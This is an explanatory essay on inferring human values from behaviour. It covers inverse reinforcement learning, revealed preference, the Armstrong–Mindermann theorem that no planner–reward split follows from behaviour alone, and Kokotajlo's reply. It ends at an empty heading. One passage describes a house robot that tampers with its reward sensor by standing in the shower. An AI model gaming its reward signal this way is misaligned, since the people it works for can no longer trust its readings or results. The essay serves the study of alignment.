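# Inferring human values after the Armstrong–Mindermann impossibility theorem

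## Background: inferring what people want from what they do

Inferring human values from behaviour means watching what people do and working back to what they want. Economists have done this for most of a century in order to judge policies. Since about 2000, computer scientists have tried to automate it so that machines can serve aims that nobody has managed to write down. This is difficult because people often act in ways that do not get them what they want. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This behaviour fits two explanations. An observer who takes it at face value would conclude that the student likes to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. An observer who knows about the planning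 fallacy, the common habit of underestimating how long a task will take, would conclude that the student wanted to finish on time but misjudged the work.

### The basic terms

A simplified version of the case, with invented numbers, introduces the vocabulary. A month before the deadline, the student can work full days or half days on the paper. The probability of finishing it is 0.9 with full days and 0.3 with half days. A finished paper is worth 10 to the student, and the free time from working half days is worth 2.

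This is a small Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (a month to go, finished, missed), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action to represent how much the person wants it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most versions add a discount factor, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. A policy is the complete rule for what the person does in every state. Here, the only choice of interest is between full days and half days.

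Full days are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and half days are worth 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. Regret is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one for the true reward function, so the student who works half days has a regret of 4. The student might choose half days because of a mistaken belief that they also give a 0.9 chance of finishing, which would make them worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy if p(R) equals that policy.

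The student's policy has other compatible pairs. Suppose someone judges the odds correctly but cares little about the paper, so that finishing is worth 2 and free time is also worth 2. For this person, full days are worth 1.8 and half days 2.6, so they work half days too. An assistant that mistook the overconfident student for this person would protect the student's free afternoons and neglect the paper, which is 4 worse by the student's real reward function.

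### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for a policy that maximises reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this problem in 1964, but *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it its standard form in machine learning. In that form, an observer who knows the states, actions and transition probabilities watches someone act optimally and looks for the reward function.

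Imitation learning copies a person's behaviour without inferring a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann say a reward function is better when the machine must outperform the person or work in a new environment, or when people need to understand its goal. A copied policy of "half days" doesn't show what the student would want if the deadline moved by a month, but a reward function can be combined with the new dates to work that out. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a test in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by imitation failed completely, while the one with an inferred reward function developed a new crawling gait. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route preference function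 with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Real travellers do not always take the best route, so an IRL method needs some allowance for imperfection. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality: the person picks better actions more often, with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

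where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. In the student's case the two actions differ in value by 4. With β = 1 the formula gives full days a probability of 98 percent, with β = 0.1 about 60 percent, and with β = 0 an even chance. A negative β favours the worse option. Shah and colleagues write the formula without β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

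Economists derived the same formula in a different way, which Rawat and Rust review. They assumed that each option carries an extra reward that the person sees but the observer does not. The person always picks the best option, but can look erratic to the observer. If the hidden rewards follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choice probabilities match the formula above exactly, with 1/β as the scale of those rewards. Some early IRL work instead treated the same randomness as error. The two communities have therefore fitted the same equation to behaviour while disagreeing about whether a surprising choice reflects a mistake or a preference, and the fit cannot show which interpretation is right.

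The formula works well for scattered slips but badly for errors that all go in the same direction. With β = 1, it gives the student's choice of half days a probability of 0.018 if the paper is worth 10 and 0.69 if the paper is worth only 2. Observing that choice once thus favours the false reward function by 38 to 1, and a second paper handled the same way raises this to nearly 1,500 to 1. More data of the same kind makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer because the assumed model of the person doesn't match how the person really behaves, a problem called misspecification.

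### Two older ambiguities

Even without errors, behaviour does not single out one reward function, because a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy equally good. The reward function is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions made do not determine it uniquely, or even up to harmless differences.

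Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the causes of this ambiguity. Some of it is representational. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change how an optimal agent behaves in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. We don't need to resolve this ambiguity, because no decision depends on it. (Under the Boltzmann formula the scale does affect behaviour, but only through its product with β, so doubling the rewards and halving β changes nothing.) Amin and Singh also set aside the constant reward function. Observation can never rule it out, but someone with no preferences wouldn't mind a wrong guess.

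The rest of the ambiguity is experimental, meaning that it comes from observing an agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh draw a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find a square y rewarding, but less so, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls distinguishes the two explanations. In one rearranged maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how rewarding it is compared with x.

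An observer who can rearrange the environment at will needs few experiments to infer the agent's rewards. Amin and Singh first give the agent straight choices between staying in one state and moving to another. Many such pairs fit into a single experiment, so each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. At every remaining state, they then offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until the agent switches. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. Estimates from a single environment are much less accurate. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes with a top reward of 10, the best single-maze method they tried still had an error of more than 5 in the estimated reward of at least one square.

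Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a similar result for noisy agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k unknown numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, corresponding to the value of being in each state, so an observer who sees only one environment cannot tell whether the person likes an action for itself or for where it leads. Watching the same person in a second environment with sufficiently different dynamics, or with a different discount factor, determines the reward function up to a constant.

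One of these ambiguities is harmless, and more observation resolves the other. But both results depend on knowing the planner in advance. Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, and Cao and colleagues assume Boltzmann noise with a known β. The student fits neither assumption, and may make the same underestimate on ten different papers with ten different deadlines. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a further kind of unidentifiability, which observation in many environments need not remove, and it is the subject of their theorem.

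### Revealed preference and its critics

Economists had already encountered much of this. In 1938 Paul Samuelson introduced what became known as revealed preference, which *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference* (Sakai, 2022) describes as a bold break with ordinal utility. Ordinal utility explained choices by a ranking of goods in the consumer's mind, whereas Samuelson's approach started from the choices themselves. If a person's choices are consistent, meaning that whatever she picks from a large set she also picks from any smaller subset that contains it, then some ranking reproduces all of them.

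Such a ranking is useful in the same way as a reward function. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so past data contain little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then used the estimate to predict the effects of tax rates that Danes had never faced.

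The ranking may not match what the person *wants*. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who knows what makes him happy but, through some fault in his "operating system", consistently picks whatever makes him least happy. His choices pass every test of consistency, yet the preferences an economist would infer from them are the exact reverse of his own. This extreme example is enough to show that consistency is no evidence of success. The economist Amartya Sen had long argued that preference and choice must be distinguished. Hédoin (2016) reports that Samuelson's modern followers reply that their theory never denied that motives lie behind choices. This reply defends the theory as a description of behaviour, but it is less help in finding out what would be good for the person. *How are preferences revealed* calls a person's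 actual interests normative preferences, and lists circumstances in which they are likely to differ from choices, including complicated decisions, little personal experience, and choices made by default.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, go further and argue that choices alone cannot reveal well-being, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people, because well-being may depend on the options a person has as well as the one she takes. For example, someone who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and be happier without the opportunity. Her choices are the same in either case. Kőszegi and Rabin call the underlying theorem "mathematically trivial" and conclude that every welfare claim in economics rests on some assumption that choices cannot confirm.

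*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), by Köszegi and Rabin, shows how a modest assumption can reveal a mistake. A woman watches a fair coin land heads six times and then bets on tails, even though a bet on heads offers a better chance of winning the same dollar. If she values the dollar equally however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. If she then chooses to receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads for the next flip, she evidently prefers blueberries, because she thinks tails is more likely. Her choice does not improve her chance of getting them, but it still shows her preference. Köszegi and Rabin write that preferences "are revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior."

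The method would suit the student, who could be offered a small bet on finishing within two weeks. Taking the bet and losing would reveal a false belief. This works because the belief can be checked against the actual finishing date. The method is less useful when there is no such fact to check. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that someone who never removes temptations may be naive about her self-control, or may dislike restraining herself and know exactly what she is doing, and that we cannot tell which is true in simple settings.

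### Christiano's "easy goal inference problem"

In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the question to AI systems that would watch a user, infer what the user wants and act on it. To isolate the hard part, he assumed that the system had unlimited computing power and the user's complete policy, a lookup table of what the user would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He called this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out the practical difficulties of inference, and he judged it wide open.

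His argument depends on what the reward function is for. If the aim is to match a human expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfectly accurate model also reproduces the expert's mistakes, so it cannot outperform the expert. To do better, the system must separate the behaviour worth keeping from the mistakes, which requires a model of the expert's errors. The error model is therefore "the main affair". Predictive accuracy cannot guide the choice of error model, because the lookup table already predicts everything the person does. In the student's case, "wants the paper, misjudges the time" and "wants the free time" predict the same half days but differ on what a helpful assistant should do next.

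Christiano thought IRL could work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He doubted that it could work for designing a city or running a company. He also did not expect psychology to provide an adequate error model, because describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals seemed to him about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour. A principled answer to what the brain optimises might be "reproductive success", which is not what people mean by a person's values.

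This argument was informal, so it did not rule out an inference method that could separate wants from errors in the lookup table. Armstrong and Mindermann looked for a proof in the same idealised setting, where the observer already knows the whole policy.

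## What the theorem proves, and when it applies

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup knows the person's complete policy and every transition probability in the environment, so any remaining ambiguity can't come from a shortage of data.

The environment is a Markov decision process without its reward function. Any reward function with values between −1 and 1 is a candidate for what the person wants. Any planner is a candidate too, even one that does not resemble human thinking or that ignores the reward function it receives. Policies are deterministic and depend only on the present state, but the results also apply to behavior that depends on memory or appears random, because a state can include the whole history up to that point and a deterministic policy can imitate randomness.

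### Every reward function fits every policy

By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Also, for every planner that can produce π, there is a reward function that makes it do so.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The second half holds by definition, since a planner can produce π only if it returns π for some reward function. Observing behaviour can therefore rule out planners but not reward functions. A planner that always returns "full days" cannot belong to the student who works half days. But the student may want to finish the paper, to miss the deadline, or to achieve something unrelated to either, because for each of these goals some planner returns "half days".

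It is natural to object that a planner that ignores its input is not a serious account of anybody. That is true, but the observer did not learn it by watching the student. In probabilistic terms, an observer who wants to update on behaviour needs the probability of the policy given each reward function,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. This quantity is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. Treating all planners as equally likely does not help. Suppose that there are four possible policies. Whatever the reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners turn it into the observed policy, so the observed policy has a probability of 1/4 under every reward function. Seeing it leaves the observer's opinion about the reward function exactly where it was.

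Armstrong and Mindermann present this as an instance of the is–ought problem. The philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is. In Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison, the person's behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the missing premise is an assumption about the planner. The two problems are alike only in logical form, because a statement about what someone wants is not a moral claim. Such a statement guides action only when a machine tries to maximise the reward function.

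### How much a wrong guess can cost

Theorem 1 concerns what an observer can know. A second result concerns what an assistant can achieve when it acts for a person whose reward function it does not know. It comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines that see a possibly false reading of their own reward. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. They proved that if any reward function and any kind of corruption are possible, then for every policy π

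max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R).

Reg(π, R) is the regret of policy π when R is the true reward function. The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. This means every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could incur.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the machine receives the same readings. The machine therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. For the pair of worlds with the most reward at stake, its average regret is half of the maximum, so its regret in at least one of them is at least half of the maximum. The robot cannot avoid this regret by leaving the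 shower to bake cakes, because the reading for cakes may be the false one.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to human behaviour, with the unknown planner taking the place of the unknown corruption. Suppose, for example, that an assistant must book a holiday by the sea or in the mountains, and the person's reward for each is between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the person rates one option 1 and the other −1 and the assistant books the wrong one. An assistant that always books the sea could therefore have a regret of 2. For such a person, an assistant that tosses a fair coin gets an average reward of 0, so its expected regret is 1 whichever option the person prefers. This is half the maximum, and no other policy guarantees less, because booking the sea with probability q gives an expected regret of 2(1 − q) if the person prefers the sea and 2q if they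 prefer the mountains, and at least one of these is 1 or more. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a repeated version of this case, with two states of which only one is rewarding. The best available policy alternates between them and loses half of the attainable value.

The coin toss ignores everything the assistant has seen of the person, yet no inference from past holidays has a better worst-case guarantee. Inferring tastes from past bookings will still work well for people who book what they like. The bound matters to the extent that one takes seriously the possibility of a mountain lover who has booked the sea every year. It is also only a lower limit on worst-case regret. An assistant that picks one compatible reward function and maximises it can do worse than half, as the one that always books the sea does.

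Armstrong and Mindermann proved a version of the bound in their first draft, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017). When they submitted the paper to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, a reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already established the bound, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more weight on their argument about simplicity. In the published paper, they credit Everitt and colleagues with the bound and call the simplicity argument their main result.

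### Three degenerate explanations

That argument depends on three planner–reward pairs that fit any policy and are plainly wrong about people. To illustrate them, suppose the student chooses between work and rest in two situations, resting a month before the deadline and working the night before it.

The indifferent planner returns this policy whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann pair this planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere. This pair describes the student as wanting nothing and following a fixed routine.

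The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward in the present situation. It is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the student does and 0 to everything else. On this account, the student wants to rest a month ahead and to work through the last night, and does both.

Negating a planner p makes it flip the sign of the reward function before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The anti-greedy planner is the negation of the greedy one, so it picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. It is paired with the negated reward function, which gives −1 to whatever the student does. Together, they describe a student who always does what they least want to do.

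| Situation and action | Reward in the indifferent pair | Reward in the greedy pair | Reward in the anti-greedy pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month before: rest (what the student does) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A month before: work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The night before: rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The night before: work (what the student does) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An AI that acted for the student and maximised the reward function would behave very differently depending on which pair it had accepted.

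With the zero reward function, every course of action is equally good, so the AI would have no reason to help with the paper rather than delete it.

With the greedy pair's reward function, the AI would copy the student, because copying earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The AI would rest a month before the deadline because the student does, and it would never correct the habit that causes the trouble.

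With the anti-greedy pair's reward function, the AI would do anything except what the student does. It would start work a month ahead, which happens to be a good idea, and rest the night before whether or not the paper was finished. The student's policy also covers the rest of life, including eating when hungry and looking before crossing the road, so the AI would do neither on the student's behalf.

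The greedy pair's reward function gives the maximum reward at every step for copying the student, so a perfectly rational planner with the same reward function would also behave like the student. An observer can therefore always describe a person as perfectly rational, however badly things turn out for them. Econometric models also allow this. Rawat and Rust note that the reward function r(s, a) = log P(a | s), the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, always fits. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and returns the observed probabilities. Since these add up to 1, the value of every state is log 1 = 0, so the future has no effect on the calculation.

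### What a preference for simplicity achieves

The usual way to dismiss such hypotheses is Occam's razor. Every observation so far fits the rule that the sun rises every day until next Tuesday and never again, but the rule without the exception is simpler, so a learner that prefers simple rules will choose it. A preference for simplicity generally solves the no-free-lunch problem in other parts of machine learning, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not solve it for inferring human values.

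Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will print it. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a starting weight that halves with each extra bit in its shortest program.

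The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two languages the difference is at most a constant, namely the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be as large as one likes. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of a person is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. To rule out such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, which can express six basic operations in short programs:

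- add the zero reward function to a planner;
- add the greedy planner to a reward function;
- apply a planner to a reward function to obtain the policy;
- negate both the planner and the reward function;
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it;
- turn a policy into the reward function that rewards following it.

Each of these takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language. Chained together, they convert any compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs. A language is c-reasonable if neither these conversions nor negating a pair ever lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. How small c must be is a matter of intuition.

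By Proposition 7, in a c-reasonable language the three degenerate pairs are all within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. The program for the simplest compatible pair, followed by a short conversion, outputs a degenerate pair, and the conversion adds at most c bits. The conversion is short because applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, and a degenerate pair contains little besides the policy.

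Proposition 8 says that if a pair (p, R) is compatible, then so is its negation (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Negating a pair adds at most c bits to its complexity, and negating it again restores the original, so the two differ in complexity by at most c bits, however complex the original is. In the student's case, the sensible pair consists of a wish to finish the paper and a planner that underestimates how long it will take. Its negation consists of a wish not to finish, and a planner that turns every wish into its opposite and then underestimates how long that will take. An AI that accepted the sensible pair would urge the student to start early, while an AI that accepted the negation would try to stop the student from finishing the paper.

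Two pairs whose complexities are within c bits of each other can still differ greatly in probability. Under a prior that halves with every bit, a gap of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. The two propositions limit the size of the gap but don't establish which pair is simpler. Proposition 7 in particular allows the sensible pair to be the simplest of all.

Several people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that a different measure of complexity would help. The greedy pair is short to write down but slow to run, because its planner has to compute the person's choice once for every available action. An appendix to the final paper therefore considers two measures that also count running time. The indifferent pair is unaffected, since its planner just runs the policy. The other two degenerate pairs also remain nearly as simple as the policy by these measures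 if the planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then detect that the code is a wrapper around the policy and run the policy directly. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has nearly all its complexity in one of the two. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could get around this by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the others.

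Engineers rarely use Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Instead they use regularisation, which covers techniques that penalise complicated models during training. In his introduction to Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof does not clearly extend to every such technique, though he thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

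### Conjecture 9 and the arguments for it

The paper's title calls Occam's razor "insufficient". In its strongest sense, that claim requires the sensible planner–reward pair to be *more* complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove this. They conjecture (Conjecture 9 in the final paper) that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, a reasonable planner–reward pair is not among the simplest compatible pairs. A pair is reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational and what is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann have no formal definition of this, and finding one would mostly solve the original problem.

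The first draft did contain a theorem to this effect. It used a function B that records, for each situation, how far the immediate reward of the person's action falls short of the best immediate reward available. B is 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and −1 everywhere for the anti-greedy pair, so it is trivial for these degenerate pairs. For a sensible pair, B should vary between situations, because people make mistakes in some places and not in others, and because sensible plans often give up an immediate reward for a later one. If B is still complex for someone who already knows the policy, then the sensible pair must contain information that the degenerate pairs lack, and its program must be longer. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that B is still complex once the policy is known. The same reviewer called this a strong assumption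 that Armstrong and Mindermann had not justified, and asked for limits on the constants involved, but later found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. Conjecture 9 rests on three kinds of qualitative argument.

The first is that human error is complicated. In the anchoring bias, an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate or offer towards it, so someone who has just seen a high random number will offer more for a bottle of wine. Most people would call this a mistake, but someone who pays more for the same bottle in an elegant restaurant may just enjoy the setting. In both cases an incidental feature of the surroundings changes what a person will pay, and telling error from taste requires a good deal of knowledge about people. Humans find this easy because they do it all the time, but it may still need a long program. Any sensible planner has to make the distinction correctly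 for anchoring, overconfidence, the planning fallacy and many other biases, along with their exceptions and interactions.

The second argument is that judgements about rationality vary between people and cultures. A family that goes into debt to pay for a wedding may look reckless to one observer and dutiful to another, even if both know exactly what the family did and would do. Any particular division of the family's policy into wants and errors therefore includes choices that the policy does not settle, and encoding that extra information takes a longer program.

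The third argument is that philosophers, economists and psychologists have long tried to give a simple account of which parts of behaviour express a person's preferences, and none has succeeded. This is some evidence that no simple account exists, although a short program can be hard to find.

If Conjecture 9 were false, an observer who favors simpler pairs might arrive at a sensible one. But Proposition 8 would still apply, so flipping both signs in that pair would change its complexity by at most c bits.

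### Alice's poker hand

In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add an example in which every candidate describes a recognisable kind of person, because the degenerate pairs are so odd that the ambiguity can look like a mathematical trick. Alice is playing Texas hold 'em against Bob and must either call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold and give up the pot. She has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, which would give him four of a kind. This is very unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently.

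Alice may want to win the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. She may judge Bob's cards either by the odds or by his manner.

| | Alice wants to win money | Alice wants to lose to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| She goes by the odds and expects to win | call | fold |
| She goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose | fold | call |

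If Alice calls, either she wants the money and believes from the odds that she has the better hand, or she wants to lose and believes from Bob's manner that he does. Her choice rules out the other two combinations of motive and belief, but it doesn't rule out any single motive or belief. As in Proposition 8, the second explanation reverses both what she wants and how that leads her to act, but here neither explanation seems absurd.

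In a follow-up essay, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong concedes that in real life we would soon find out what Alice wanted. We could see how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. The glimpse would be especially useful because it would remove any doubt about her beliefs, much as the actual finishing date exposes the student's. But each of these tests depends on an assumption about people, such as that Alice tells her friends the truth or acts sensibly on what she sees. Without such assumptions, we could not rule out an agent who wants Bob but acts exactly as a money-loving Alice would in every situation. Such an agent would not be human as we understand humans. This makes Armstrong optimistic, and he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because people already share most of the assumptions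 they need to read one another.

Another way to find out would be to look inside Alice's head. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that could be running there. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call in this hand, but a reader of the code would say that Alice wants money if she is running the first and Bob if she is running the second. Theorem 1 doesn't exclude this method, because it concerns the policy and not the mechanism that produces it. But the reader relies on names such as "chance of winning", which could be misleading in a program and don't exist in a brain.

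A simpler machine shows how much depends on the labels. In Armstrong's post, an agent's entire program is to press button 0 until an outsider presses a button X, then switch to button 1, and switch back if the outsider presses X again. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case pressing X coerces it. It may want to press button 1, in which case pressing X frees it from a constraint. Or it may always do what it wants, in which case pressing X changes its tastes. (The final paper has a further appendix on machines that override people's preferences in this way.) Knowing the whole program doesn't settle which reading is right, because no part of it corresponds to wanting.

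### Checking whether a problem falls under the theorem

Many difficulties in inferring what people want are unrelated to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The following questions help determine whether the theorem applies to a given problem.

- Would the question remain open if the observer knew everything the person would do in every situation? If not, the trouble is a shortage of data or of varied environments, and more observation will help.

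- Does anyone need to separate wants from errors? Predicting or copying a person takes only the policy. A navigation app that suggests the route most drivers take does not face the problem, but an app that tells drivers they would be happier with a different route does.

- Is behaviour the only evidence? Speech, facial expressions and answers to a questionnaire all count as behaviour. They reveal a reward function only if the observer assumes something about how they relate to what the person wants. Evidence about inner workings falls outside the theorem, but someone still has to decide which part of the mechanism counts as a preference.

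- What has the observer assumed about the planner? If the planner is known, only the two older ambiguities remain. If any planner is possible, the theorem applies in full. With a short list of planners, the answer lies in between. The first draft discusses a study in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred the restaurant preferences of simulated agents from a list of six planners, none of which worked against its own goals. The method performed decently, but some of its conclusions had the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or it fails to foresee temptation". As Armstrong and Mindermann observe, this narrows down the combination of planner and reward function and not the reward function itself.

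- Are there examples of behaviour for which someone already knows the reward function? Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, conclude from the theorem that a method must either assume a model of how people behave or learn one from data, and they learn from examples of this kind. Their guarantee holds only if people behave in the new cases as they did in the examples. The known reward functions also have to come from somewhere, and observed behaviour alone cannot supply them.

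- Do the remaining explanations call for different actions? The regret bound covers every possible reward function, including the exact opposite of the true one. If other knowledge has excluded most of them and the rest agree on what to do, the ambiguity costs nothing. An assistant that backs up the student's files serves the student who values the paper at 10 and also the one who values it at 2. An assistant that has to decide whether to protect the student's free afternoons needs to know which of the two it is working for.

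## Whether preferring simple explanations is enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that several implausible accounts of a person are almost as simple as the simplest one, but they only conjectured that the sensible account is more complex. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, replied that the sensible account might be the simplest. If so, an observer could learn what a person wants by picking the shortest compatible planner–reward pair, without assuming anything about people.

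A preference for simplicity helps in supervised learning, where a program sees some labelled examples and has to label the rest. If every labelling is equally likely, no method beats any other on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods do better than others when simple labellings are more likely, although the advantage may be small. In that setting, rival hypotheses disagree about examples still to come, so new data can rule out the wrong ones. But compatible planner–reward pairs agree about everything the person would ever do, so observing more behaviour can't show which pair is right.

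### Kokotajlo's argument from physics

Kokotajlo's main objection is that the same reasoning would rule out finding the laws of physics by preferring simple theories. Physicists explain the whole history of events, E, by initial conditions C and laws L, with L(C) = E. Two degenerate pairs also produce E. In one, the initial conditions are empty and the only law is that E happens. In the other, the initial conditions are E itself and the laws do nothing. Each is only slightly longer than the simplest pair, because it can contain the shortest program for E. Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply, because the true laws and conditions are complicated, they contain information that the history lacks, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. Yet few people would conclude that a preference for simplicity cannot lead to the true laws.

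According to Kokotajlo, the mistake is to infer "is more complex" from "contains more information". Many programs produce the same policy, so each program contains details that the policy lacks. This is true even of the shortest program, whose length is by definition the policy's complexity. The sensible pair can therefore be complicated and informative and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Kokotajlo calls this possibility the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis.

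Suppose, using invented figures, that a list of all the student's choices over a lifetime of deadlines takes 1,000 bits. A program for someone who wants to finish on time, but expects every task to take half as long as it does, generates the same choices in 300 bits. The shortest indifferent planner that produces these choices contains the 300-bit program and ignores the reward function it receives. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the total is 320. Under a prior that halves with every bit, the sensible pair is about a million times as probable. This is consistent with Proposition 7, because 20 bits may well be within its margin c.

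The hypothesis could also fail in this example. The rule "start when the days left are half the days the task needs" gives the same choices without mentioning any wish. If that rule takes 250 bits, an indifferent planner built on it takes 270 bits and is favoured over the sensible pair by a billion to one. Including a wish shortens the program only if the wish accounts for many kinds of behaviour. Whether human wishes do this is an empirical question, which Kokotajlo did not claim to have answered.

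### Where physics and people differ

One commenter on Kokotajlo's reply pointed out that prediction needs no split in either field. In physics, the split matters for counterfactual questions, such as whether anyone would have launched a missile if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes online. If the only law is that E happens, posting the codes would have changed nothing. The commenter accepted that a search based only on length and fit might return such useless laws. They still expected better results in physics than with human values, because they thought the world probably runs on simple dynamics that stay the same whatever the starting state. By contrast, they would be "astonished" if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

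Another commenter gave a more concrete reason. A law of physics acts at every moment, so a single history contains many examples of the law turning one state into the next. A planner turns one reward function into one policy, and the observer sees only the policy. To learn the planner this way, the observer would need to see what it does with other, known reward functions. This weakens Kokotajlo's analogy considerably, although it doesn't show that the sensible pair is longer than its rivals.

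A tie between two theories also matters less in physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation can separate the two theories, and an engineer can use either. Two accounts of what a person wants can be tied in the same way but may call for opposite kinds of help. One account of someone who has never tried heroin is that they don't want it. Another is that they do want it, as their behaviour after a first dose would seem to show, and are making a mistake by abstaining. Both accounts can predict the same behaviour in every situation, but an AI that accepted the second would supply the heroin.

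### What the sensible pair must also encode

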